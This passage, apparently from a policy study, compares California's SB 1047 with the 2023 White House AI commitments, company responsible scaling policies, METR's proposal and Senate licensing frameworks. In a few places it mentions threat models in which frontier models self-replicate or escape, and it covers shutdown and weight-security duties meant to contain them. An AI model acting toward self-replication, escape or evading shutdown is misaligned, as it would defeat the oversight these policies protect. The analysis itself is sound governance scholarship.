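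"Codifies" was a fair description of SB 1047 on testing and security but an exaggeration for the bill as a whole. The industry coalition had a point when it called the bill more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment, although some of what its members called novel followed naturally from taking the tests seriously.

### How well the companies kept their word

If companies were already doing what they had promised, complying with the bill would take them little extra work. Whether they were keeping their promises was difficult to check because the White House had set up no system for doing so. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted on the day the commitments were announced that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. Outsiders had to ask the companies, and emails published by the Brennan Center for Justice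 (2025) include a December 2024 request to Amazon's press office for a statement on its progress.

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure whether companies kept the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. They searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point only where those publications showed that a company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

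The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45, though the latter had had more than fifteen months to publish something.

The result most relevant to SB 1047 is on model weights, because the bill would have made security a legal duty. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results. The lower figure fits the company scores, since three companies with two points and two with one make 8 of a possible 48 points, or 16.7 per cent.

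Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk listed in the commitment. They were also the only two that shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling, which SB 1047 left out. That average is inflated because many companies earned the points automatically by not making audio or images. The eight companies that did make audio or images averaged 84 per cent.

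A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish evidence, and a company has good reason to keep the security of its model weights confidential. The vague wording also raised some scores. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers scored each company's flagship model without testing whether it was powerful enough to fall under the July scope clause. The leading companies may already have been doing most of what they promised, so a high score does not show that the commitments changed anything.

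The study does establish that in late 2024, just after Newsom vetoed the bill, the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's place in the industry and come with evidence that outsiders can check. SB 1047's final text was closer to that standard. It set separate duties for developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters, and required that outsiders be able to check a developer's conduct against its protocol.

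*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assessed the design of the promises, not the companies' conduct. It grouped the White House commitments with the Seoul ones and three companies' own safety policies, and rated the group on six aspects of governance. The group failed on four and was rated "strained" on the other two, while American regulation of AI in medical devices failed on none. These ratings are judgements about institutions, and they cover all the voluntary measures together, so they cannot show how the 2023 promises would have fared alone. But one reason for the low ratings, that the companies can revise their commitments without anyone else's agreement, applies directly to the 2023 promises.

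### Whether the companies still stand by them

The companies had made their commitments separately from the 2023 executive order, so Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel them. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies would probably keep investing in many of the same issues even if the commitments disappeared.

Anthropic seems to have kept up most of the practices it promised in 2023, while no longer presenting them as promises to the White House. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the company had deleted the commitments from its website by March 2025, and credited a group called The Midas Project with the discovery. Co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic's page on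 voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, describes red-teaming, bug bounties, information sharing and published reports on models, all of which it promised in 2023. But under those headings the page cites the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and other pledges, not the White House ones.

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained a new set of commitments, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Three of the original seven companies, Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft, are not on that list. Elon Musk's xAI is on it, although it was not among the sixteen companies that signed the earlier commitments.

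The new accord is closer to SB 1047 than the 2023 commitments were. It includes internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). SB 1047 would also have required outside audits. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in time, much as the White House had suggested in 2023. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

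### Grading their own homework

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, made the best-known argument for moving from promises to law. Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article Wiener's office helped arrange, that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". He compared AI with medicines, aircraft and food, for which society does not accept a maker's assurances. He also thought a legal duty would "level the competitive playing field".

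Bengio complicated his own case in the same article by praising the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks. The Future of Life Institute had used the homework phrase in April against the bill itself, because the March version suggested outside audits only "as appropriate" and the institute wanted independent ones. The final bill made independent audits compulsory from 2026. This solved only part of the problem, because the developer would have chosen and hired the auditor, who would have checked compliance with the act. The company would still have made the first decision on whether its own model was too dangerous to release. Unlike with a voluntary promise, however, an auditor would have seen the unredacted records, and a court could later have found the decision unreasonable.

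The argument for voluntary measures is that they are flexible. Wang and colleagues, who do not defend the 2023 commitments, grant that such measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one approach across many countries. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the new accord as a path to a standard for self-regulation but warned that it left other questions unanswered.

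The White House revised its voluntary commitments faster than California passed SB 1047. The original scope clause was a poor fit for the companies that joined later, and the White House replaced it 53 days after publishing it. California's legislators took almost seven months to amend and pass SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

But companies can weaken a promise as quickly as they can improve it. After Anthropic loosened its own safety policy in 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development puts pressure on everyone to loosen them further. The center was not a neutral observer, since its sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives a similar explanation, that a rival can save money by spending less on safety.

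The flexibility argument is also weaker against the final bill than against the first one. The February version would have required developers to implement all covered guidance, which could have locked them into outdated methods. The August version let each developer write its own protocol, choose its own tests and change both at any time, as long as it published any material change within 30 days. The duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk stayed fixed, but better testing methods would not have made either outdated.

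Bengio's point about competition is harder for defenders of voluntary promises to answer, because a promise covers only the companies that make it. In 2023 xAI could decline to sign the commitments, but SB 1047 would have applied to it once it trained a covered model.

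## Companies' responsible scaling policies

Two months after the White House commitments, Anthropic promised in its own policy to hold back any model that failed its safety tests, which no company had promised in the commitments. OpenAI did the same before the end of 2023. SB 1047's safety and security protocol has much the same content as these policies, and the people who developed the idea behind the policies had also advised Wiener's office.

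### Deciding in advance when to stop

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published the general idea of a responsible scaling policy on 26 September 2023. The team later became a separate nonprofit, METR. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies what level of AI capability the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable until those protections improve.

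METR wanted every policy to cover five things:

- **limits**: the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue
- **protections**: the safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks
- **evaluation**: the procedure for catching early warning signs
- **response**: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and it cannot improve its protections quickly
- **accountability**: how outsiders can check and criticise the developer's conduct, and how it may change the policy.

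One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work on a biological weapon. Its developer would need controls that reliably stopped every user, including its own staff, from getting that help, and enough security to prevent anyone from stealing the weights and bypassing those controls. A developer without such controls should not use the model, even internally. If its security is inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities. SB 1047 similarly distinguished between duties that applied before training and those that applied before release.

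METR argued that people who disagreed about AI's dangers could all accept a responsible scaling policy. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a pause if the tests found something dangerous, and those who thought the worry premature would lose little if the tests found nothing. The argument depends on accurate tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new.

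The proposal included an exception that let a developer keep scaling if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. SB 1047 contained no such exception and had less need of one, because a law also binds the rivals within its reach.

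METR did not intend these policies to replace regulation, and it rewrote its passage on this point in October 2023 after readers worried that the wording might suggest otherwise. It hoped companies' experience would help governments write better rules, and it expected outsiders to want higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

### Anthropic's levels and its margin for error

Anthropic adopted a policy on 19 September, a week before METR's post. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* credits it as the first company to publish one. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the policy followed the spirit of the framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano were developing.

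Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic defined those early signs as an overall success rate of 50 per cent on a list of test tasks. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

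Each level has two sets of safeguards, one for having the model and one for using it. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if leading experts attacked it, probably for dozens of hours on each topic, and failed to get seriously dangerous help.

A developer cannot test a model continuously during training, so the model might pass a danger level between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, with the warning set at one-sixth of the effective compute at the danger level.

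Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *D*. The warning level is then *D*/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just below that level and finds nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at about

4 × *D*/6 = 2*D*/3,

which is past the warning level but still a third below the danger level. With a factor of six between tests instead of four, the model could have reached *D* before anyone tested it again. The margin also assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly and that the tests bring out what the model can do. Because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model without much computation, Anthropic promised to test every three months as well.

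If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests and continue if the old ones had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would wait until it had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

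### OpenAI's scores before and after safeguards

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It scored each model both with and without safeguards.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below with them. A model that scored high or critical without safeguards needed stronger protection against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

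Anthropic classified models without counting their safeguards, because anyone with the weights could probably remove the safeguards through further training for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. It considered safeguards only when deciding whether to release a model. SB 1047 as introduced was closer to Anthropic's approach, because a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after experts had modified the model. The final bill, which let developers take safeguards into account during testing, was closer to OpenAI's second score. Nothing in the committee's explanation of the change suggests that OpenAI's framework was the reason.

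### What the protocol had to contain

Under the bill as introduced, a developer's protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. The protocol also had to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or giving outsiders access to it.

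| Item | Introduced bill | Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and results | Name tests and results that would reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them | Tests for help with biological weapons and for self-replication, with a pass mark for the second |
| Margin for safety | "Reasonable", with no figure | A factor of six in effective compute, with tests at every factor of four |
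| Later modification | Include fine-tuning and other changes by outside experts | Include improvements costing less than 1 per cent of training |
| Protection of weights | Suited to the risk, including from sophisticated attackers | At level 3, theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states |
| Conditions for stopping | State when a full shutdown would be necessary; do not start training or release a model while an unreasonable risk remains | Pause training or delay release if the safeguards are not ready |
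| Responsible staff | Senior personnel | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board every quarter |
| Audits | Yes, by third parties "as appropriate" | No outside audit among the procedural commitments |
| Changes to the plan | Describe the procedure; send the state a new copy within 10 business days | Board approval after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication before the change takes effect |

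The bill and Anthropic's policy have the same main parts, but Anthropic's policy gives numbers where the bill used the word "reasonable". A developer with a margin of two instead of Anthropic's six would have complied with the bill if it could show that two was reasonable. Under the February rules on covered guidance, the Attorney General could have cited Anthropic's figure in response.

The two texts also share an unusual rule about competitors' models. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company excuses its dangerous model by pointing to another. The test in the introduced bill was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without access to "a covered model", meaning any covered model, so a developer could not argue that a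 rival's covered model already gave the same help. This resemblance is stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared concern about weapons, but the wording is different, and a careful drafter might have thought of the rule independently.

The bill covered much smaller harms than Anthropic's policy did. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even $200 billion is 400 times the bill's figure of $500 million. A company could therefore have met Anthropic's standard without assessing whether its model could help cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, which the bill required it to consider. Even if the drafters modeled the bill's protocol on the policy, they did not take the list of harms from it.

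By June 2024, the protocol also had to cover the danger that someone might use a covered model to modify or create models in a way that produced hazardous capabilities. Anthropic had listed autonomous AI research as a possible sign of level 4, though it called its ideas about that level an early guess.

The companies could easily meet the bill's requirement for responsible senior staff. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group, which draws members from several parts of the company and assesses risk levels and safeguards. Outside audits also had a precedent in company policy, since OpenAI's first framework called for independent third parties to audit its scores. In June the Assembly committee amended the bill to require audits from 2028 by state-accredited auditors. The final version moved the date up to 2026.

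### From a pause in training to a ban on release

The introduced bill's closest match to the companies' promises to pause was a clause requiring developers to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A similar clause covered release. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the training clause applied only at the start, so it did not require a developer to stop partway through training because of a bad test result.

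Under these clauses, a developer that could not reduce a model's risk to a reasonable level had to refrain from training or releasing it, which would have amounted to a ban on that model. Wiener (2024) played this down in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, writing on 20 May that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models". That was true in the sense that no model needed the state's permission.

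In the California Legislature's June analysis, the Assembly committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that "refrain" arguably meant only that a developer should try its best not to release a dangerous model. The committee replaced the release clause with a plain prohibition, and the training clause with a duty to take other reasonable measures against unreasonable risks.

As a result, the bill became stricter about release than it had been, but weaker than Anthropic's policy on training. After June, a developer could keep training a model that it could never lawfully release, as long as it had the required safeguards. METR and Anthropic had thought it important to be able to stop during training, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a sufficiently capable model might escape.

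### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 also required a developer to be able to shut its model down completely. As introduced, the bill defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Read literally, that included copies that strangers had downloaded, which no developer could switch off. Companies that release their models' weights publicly, often called open-source developers, feared that the bill would make such releases impossible.

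Later drafts limited the duty to machines controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator, and added a confusing exception for some licences. Wiener said in his May letter that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the text too hard to interpret.

In June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition to cover the training of a model, the model itself, and any derivatives the developer controlled. This made it clear that a developer had to be able to stop a training run. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the developer was not responsible for shutting down copies that other people controlled. The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, rather than into the model itself.

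The final bill required developers to consider, before shutting down a model, whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. A shutdown could cause harm if hospitals or power companies had come to depend on the model.

Company policies offer weaker precedent for the shutdown duty than for the rest of the protocol. Anthropic promised to develop the ability to restrict access to level 3 models in an extreme emergency. But it expected to rarely need to withdraw a released model, and it planned to keep serving existing customers with extra safeguards while it fixed a problem. The pause it promised covered only training and new releases. The bill required developers to be able to turn everything off, although it left them to specify when they would do so.

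### The positive safety determination, step by step

In the first version of SB 1047, many of a developer's duties depended on whether it had made a positive safety determination. The process had five steps:

1. Before training, the developer used all covered guidance to decide whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. It had to allow a margin for safety and consider how others might later modify the model.
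2. If it could, it certified this to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. It could then train and release the model without the protocol and most of the other safeguards.
3. If it could not, it put the protocol, the security measures and the shutdown capability in place, and then trained the model.
4. After training, it tested the model. If the results ruled out a hazardous capability, it sent the division its reasons, methods and results, and most of the duties ended.
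5. If they did not, it added safeguards before release and set requirements for developers who built on the model. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year.

The first step had a shortcut. A developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would perform worse, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities or another covered model that already had such a determination. The first comparison would rarely have helped, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations should usually beat a smaller one. The second would have helped companies that trained weaker models after a leading developer had tested and cleared its own.

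The shortcut's weakness was that the benchmarks measured general performance. A model trained mainly on biology might do worse than a general model on every common benchmark and still be more useful for making a weapon. By June the bill also required the new model to have no greater "general capability" than the model it was compared with, but this did not solve the problem of specialised models.

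A positive safety determination under the bill resembled Anthropic's finding that Claude 2 was below level 3. In both cases the developer compared a model with a defined danger level, left a margin and allowed for later improvements. The consequences differed. Anthropic still had to secure a level 2 model's weights, publish documentation and test the model regularly for signs of level 3. The bill exempted a model with a positive determination from nearly all its safeguards, though the developer still had to report safety incidents.

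The bill treated mistakes more harshly than Anthropic did. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model, it would investigate and revise its policy. A Californian developer would have had to certify its finding about a model under penalty of perjury, though an honest mistake is not perjury. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version protected developers that made a good-faith error if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied with the other duties. A developer that discovered its mistake six months after releasing the model would have missed that deadline.

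Another oddity of the February bill was that it applied the penalty of perjury to the finding made before training, when the developer had the least evidence, but did not mention it for the finding made after testing. The committee suggested making the certification rules consistent, and by June the perjury clause covered both findings.

### The catch-22

The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the first step "a perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. The Senate committee replied that developers could still train without a positive determination if they had the safeguards in place.

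The committee was right about that, but its answer did not address the separate clause against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. A developer could not satisfy that clause by testing its own model either, although good security and a sound protocol would usually have made the risk reasonable. The coalition had found a real weakness in the first step. If almost nobody could make the determination before training, there was little reason to ask for it then.

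The drafters tried to fix the exemption. They renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and said that a developer "may determine" before training whether a model qualified, which made that step optional. The test changed from reasonably excluding a hazardous capability to giving "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one, and the bill specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The Chamber of Commerce repeated its objection in nearly the same words, though the change to "may" had removed any remaining basis for arguing that developers had to make a finding before training.

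The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June anyway. It agreed with the Chamber that asking developers to assess a model before it existed put them in an impossible position. It also saw little sense in exempting some models above the computing threshold from all the later requirements, since the bill treated all such models as inherently risky.

The Chamber of Commerce had won the argument, but the amendment gave developers more work by requiring every developer of a covered model to have a protocol and a risk assessment, even if the model was harmless. This brought the bill closer to Anthropic's policy in one respect, since Anthropic kept basic safeguards on every frontier model. But it also removed a reward for good test results. In May, Wiener had told developers they would be "in the clear" if their model showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities. After June, a good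 result made it easier to justify releasing the model, but the developer still had to keep its protocol and file its certificates.

### The link to Wiener's office

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in September 2023 that SB 294, his first sketch of the bill, would require AI labs "to practice responsible scaling". The phrase was in the legislation too, judging by BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*, which lists responsible scaling among the aims of the roughly three-page text. METR's post opens by saying that the team had been consulting with several parties on responsible scaling policies, and its footnote cites the announcement by "a California State Senator".

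SB 294 also matches METR's five components. Companies would have had to disclose which risks they tested for (evaluation), what they would do about warning signs (response), what further safety measures they would take (protections), and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model (limits). A reviewing body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits (accountability).

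TIME reported on SB 294 on 13 September, six days before Anthropic's policy took effect and thirteen days before METR published its post, so neither publication can have been the source of the sketch. More likely, all three drew on the same people. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, METR credits Christiano with much of the idea's content and design, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice.

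The evidence is weaker for SB 1047 itself. By February 2024 the drafters could have read both companies' policies, and Anthropic had said it hoped its own would inspire policymakers. The drafters could also have used guidance the British government published in October 2023. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares that guidance with Anthropic's policy and finds enough common ground to assess one against the other.

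The bill's supporters described industry practices only in general terms. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors, said in the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that California should adopt "industry-leading best practices". Wiener wrote in May that many developers already tested for catastrophic risks and that the bill's goal was "simply to build on those industry best practices". He thought their existing tests would substantially meet its requirements. The Assembly committee referred more cautiously to procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

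None of these statements mentions Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's. There is documentary evidence that the general idea of a written plan with tests, warning signs and responses reached Wiener's work through the Alignment Research Center. The only evidence that particular clauses of SB 1047's protocol came from either company's policy is their similar structure.

Two other documents came too late to influence the bill's original design. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit four days later. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

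Both documents appeared in time to influence the June amendments, but that month the Assembly committee removed the bill's clause against starting dangerous training runs. The Seoul promise covered development as well as release, so legislators following it would have had a reason to keep the clause. The committee explained its main amendments by citing loopholes, unclear wording and complaints about the bill.

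### What the companies changed on their own

Anthropic and OpenAI could revise their policies without outside approval, and both did, sometimes toward more safety and sometimes toward less.

In October 2024 Anthropic began allowing up to six months, rather than three, between tests for improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Anthropic still required tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the safety margin calculated for larger training runs did not change. But improvements that needed little computation could now go unnoticed for longer.

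Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company reasoned that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. METR had anticipated this argument in 2023, but the exception it allowed required a developer to say publicly that its scaling was no longer safe. The new policy did add regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

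In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The new version allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The first version also allowed the release of a dangerous model if safeguards brought its risk score down to medium. OpenAI now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient without requiring the model to reach a lower score.

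OpenAI's policy changed more clearly for the most dangerous models. In 2023 it promised to stop developing any model that still posed a critical risk after safeguards. In 2025 it promised to have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risks, even for a model it had no plans to release. The new promise gave OpenAI more room to continue development, but it also made explicit that an unreleased model could be dangerous.

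Two other changes in April 2025 clearly loosened OpenAI's policy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's first policy and the introduced version of SB 1047 had both ruled out this kind of comparison with competitors.

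Google DeepMind moved the other way on persuasion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The document also has a section on how the company updates and approves the framework, which METR had wanted every policy to include and SB 1047 would have required.

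SB 1047 would not have stopped a company from making such revisions to its protocol. The bill's versions required the developer to report or publish a change, but none required the state to approve it. A developer could have removed a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did, and told the public afterwards.

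## Proposals in Congress for licensing, incident reporting and public computing

SB 1047 would have let a developer change its safety protocol or release a model without the state's permission. Some stricter proposals in Congress would have required a federal licence. SB 1047's provisions for incident reporting and a public computing cluster had federal counterparts, though nobody documented a link to either.

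### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman would start with "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also revoke licences. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, and an agency that could recall a model already in use.

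In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the part of Altman's written testimony that supported safety testing, but left out his next sentence, which suggested licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capability. The safeguards the committee was defending did not include a licence. Its analysis shows that legislators used the testimony to defend the bill, but not that the drafters relied on it when writing the bill.

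Altman later changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to a report quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Fortune (2025) contrasted this testimony with his earlier appearance and quoted him as wanting "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### Two Senate frameworks

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates it to 7 September. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

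The framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would have made companies register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body would have had the power to audit applicants. Its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about industry capture and about people moving between the regulator and the companies.

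A second group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a narrower scheme on 16 April 2024 that covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, described it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI.

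| | Blumenthal-Hawley | SB 1047 as introduced | Romney-Reed-Moran-King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Over 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or meant for work in one of the four risk areas |
| Overseer | A new independent body | A division of the state's Department of Technology | An interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency |
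| Permission | A licence, tied to safety programmes | None | A licence before release |
| Official checks | Audits of applicants | Review of the developer's own certifications | Evaluation of each model's safeguards |

The second framework had tiered licences. A low-risk model could have been released as open source, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers. SB 1047 had no explicit middle category, but a developer could have restricted access to a model to reduce its risk to a reasonable level.

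### The Frontier Model Division's powers

The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings. Under the introduced text, it would also have written safety guidance, accredited outside auditors for three years at a time, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and published incident reports without naming the developers. An advisory committee would have told the governor when an AI emergency might justify special powers. The Division could have charged fees, but only enough to cover its reasonable costs.

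The Division could not have refused a certification, granted or withdrawn permission to release a model, or brought a lawsuit itself. The text also gave it no express power to inspect a company. To fill this gap, the Future of Life Institute proposed in comments to the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill either let the Division audit developers or require audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. Legislators chose the second option in June.

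Both the bill's duties and the conditions for a Blumenthal-Hawley licence include risk management, testing and incident reporting. Both plans also had the overseer track developments in the technology and its economic effects. But these are common features of safety regulation, and the companies' own policies already included several of them. The resemblance is the only evidence of borrowing, since the two share no wording and no statement by Wiener or either committee connects the bill to the framework.

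Wiener introduced SB 1047 five months after the senators published their framework, so the framework could have influenced the bill. It probably did not influence his earlier sketch, SB 294, which TIME reported on less than a week after the framework was published.

### Whether the bill was licensing in effect

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to what it called misconceptions about SB 1047, writing that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

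A licence makes an activity illegal until an official approves it, and the introduced bill required no such approval. A developer that ruled out hazardous capabilities by testing a finished model could submit its certification up to 30 days after release. If the Division thought the tests were poor, it could advise the Attorney General to sue for a penalty. A court could block the model or order its deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

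The bill was arguably a form of licensing, because a developer without a positive safety determination needed a protocol before it could start training, and the protocol had to meet any further criteria the Division set in guidance. Demanding enough criteria could have kept a company from training a model, just as a refused licence would. But the company would have judged for itself whether it met them and gone ahead at its own risk, without waiting for an agency that might be slow or short of staff.

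The June amendments made the comparison with licensing much stronger. From 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, so an auditor could have prevented a lawful release by withholding the certificate. The Division would have accredited the auditors and, from 2027, set the computing thresholds. The Assembly committee recognised that these two powers would let the Division decide whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it.

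The committee denied that the bill was licensing in the same document that proposed its most licence-like rule. The state would not have issued the certificate, as the committee said, but that would have made little difference to a developer waiting to release a model. The final bill required a yearly audit but did not make a certificate a condition of release. The February and August versions were not licensing regimes, but the June version would have come close to one from 2028.

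Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had called for licensing in 2023. *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023), its open letter with the Future of Life Institute, argued that licences could address both present harms and future catastrophes. This history makes opponents' suspicions easier to understand. It also suggests that the February text left out a licence by choice, since at least one group behind the bill knew the alternative well.

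### The April framework and the date test

The Romney group's framework looks more like SB 1047 than Blumenthal and Hawley's does. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, had sellers of computing power vet their customers, and required safeguards and cybersecurity before release. But it appeared ten weeks after Wiener introduced the bill and two weeks after the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, so it cannot have been a source for the original text.

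The Press Herald quoted Romney as saying the senators had spent "the last several months" on the framework. Drafts might therefore have existed in February, but there is no evidence that Wiener's office saw one. A simpler explanation for the likeness is that SB 1047 and the framework both drew on the 2023 order. The letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024) credits the order with the threshold and suggests also using its figure for large purchases of computing power.

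The senators' framework appeared early enough to influence the June amendments, including the auditor's certificate. But the Future of Life Institute's request for independent audits better explains the certificate, because the California Senate committee had already printed the request in its analysis for the 2 April hearing. The Assembly committee did not mention the framework when it explained its amendments.

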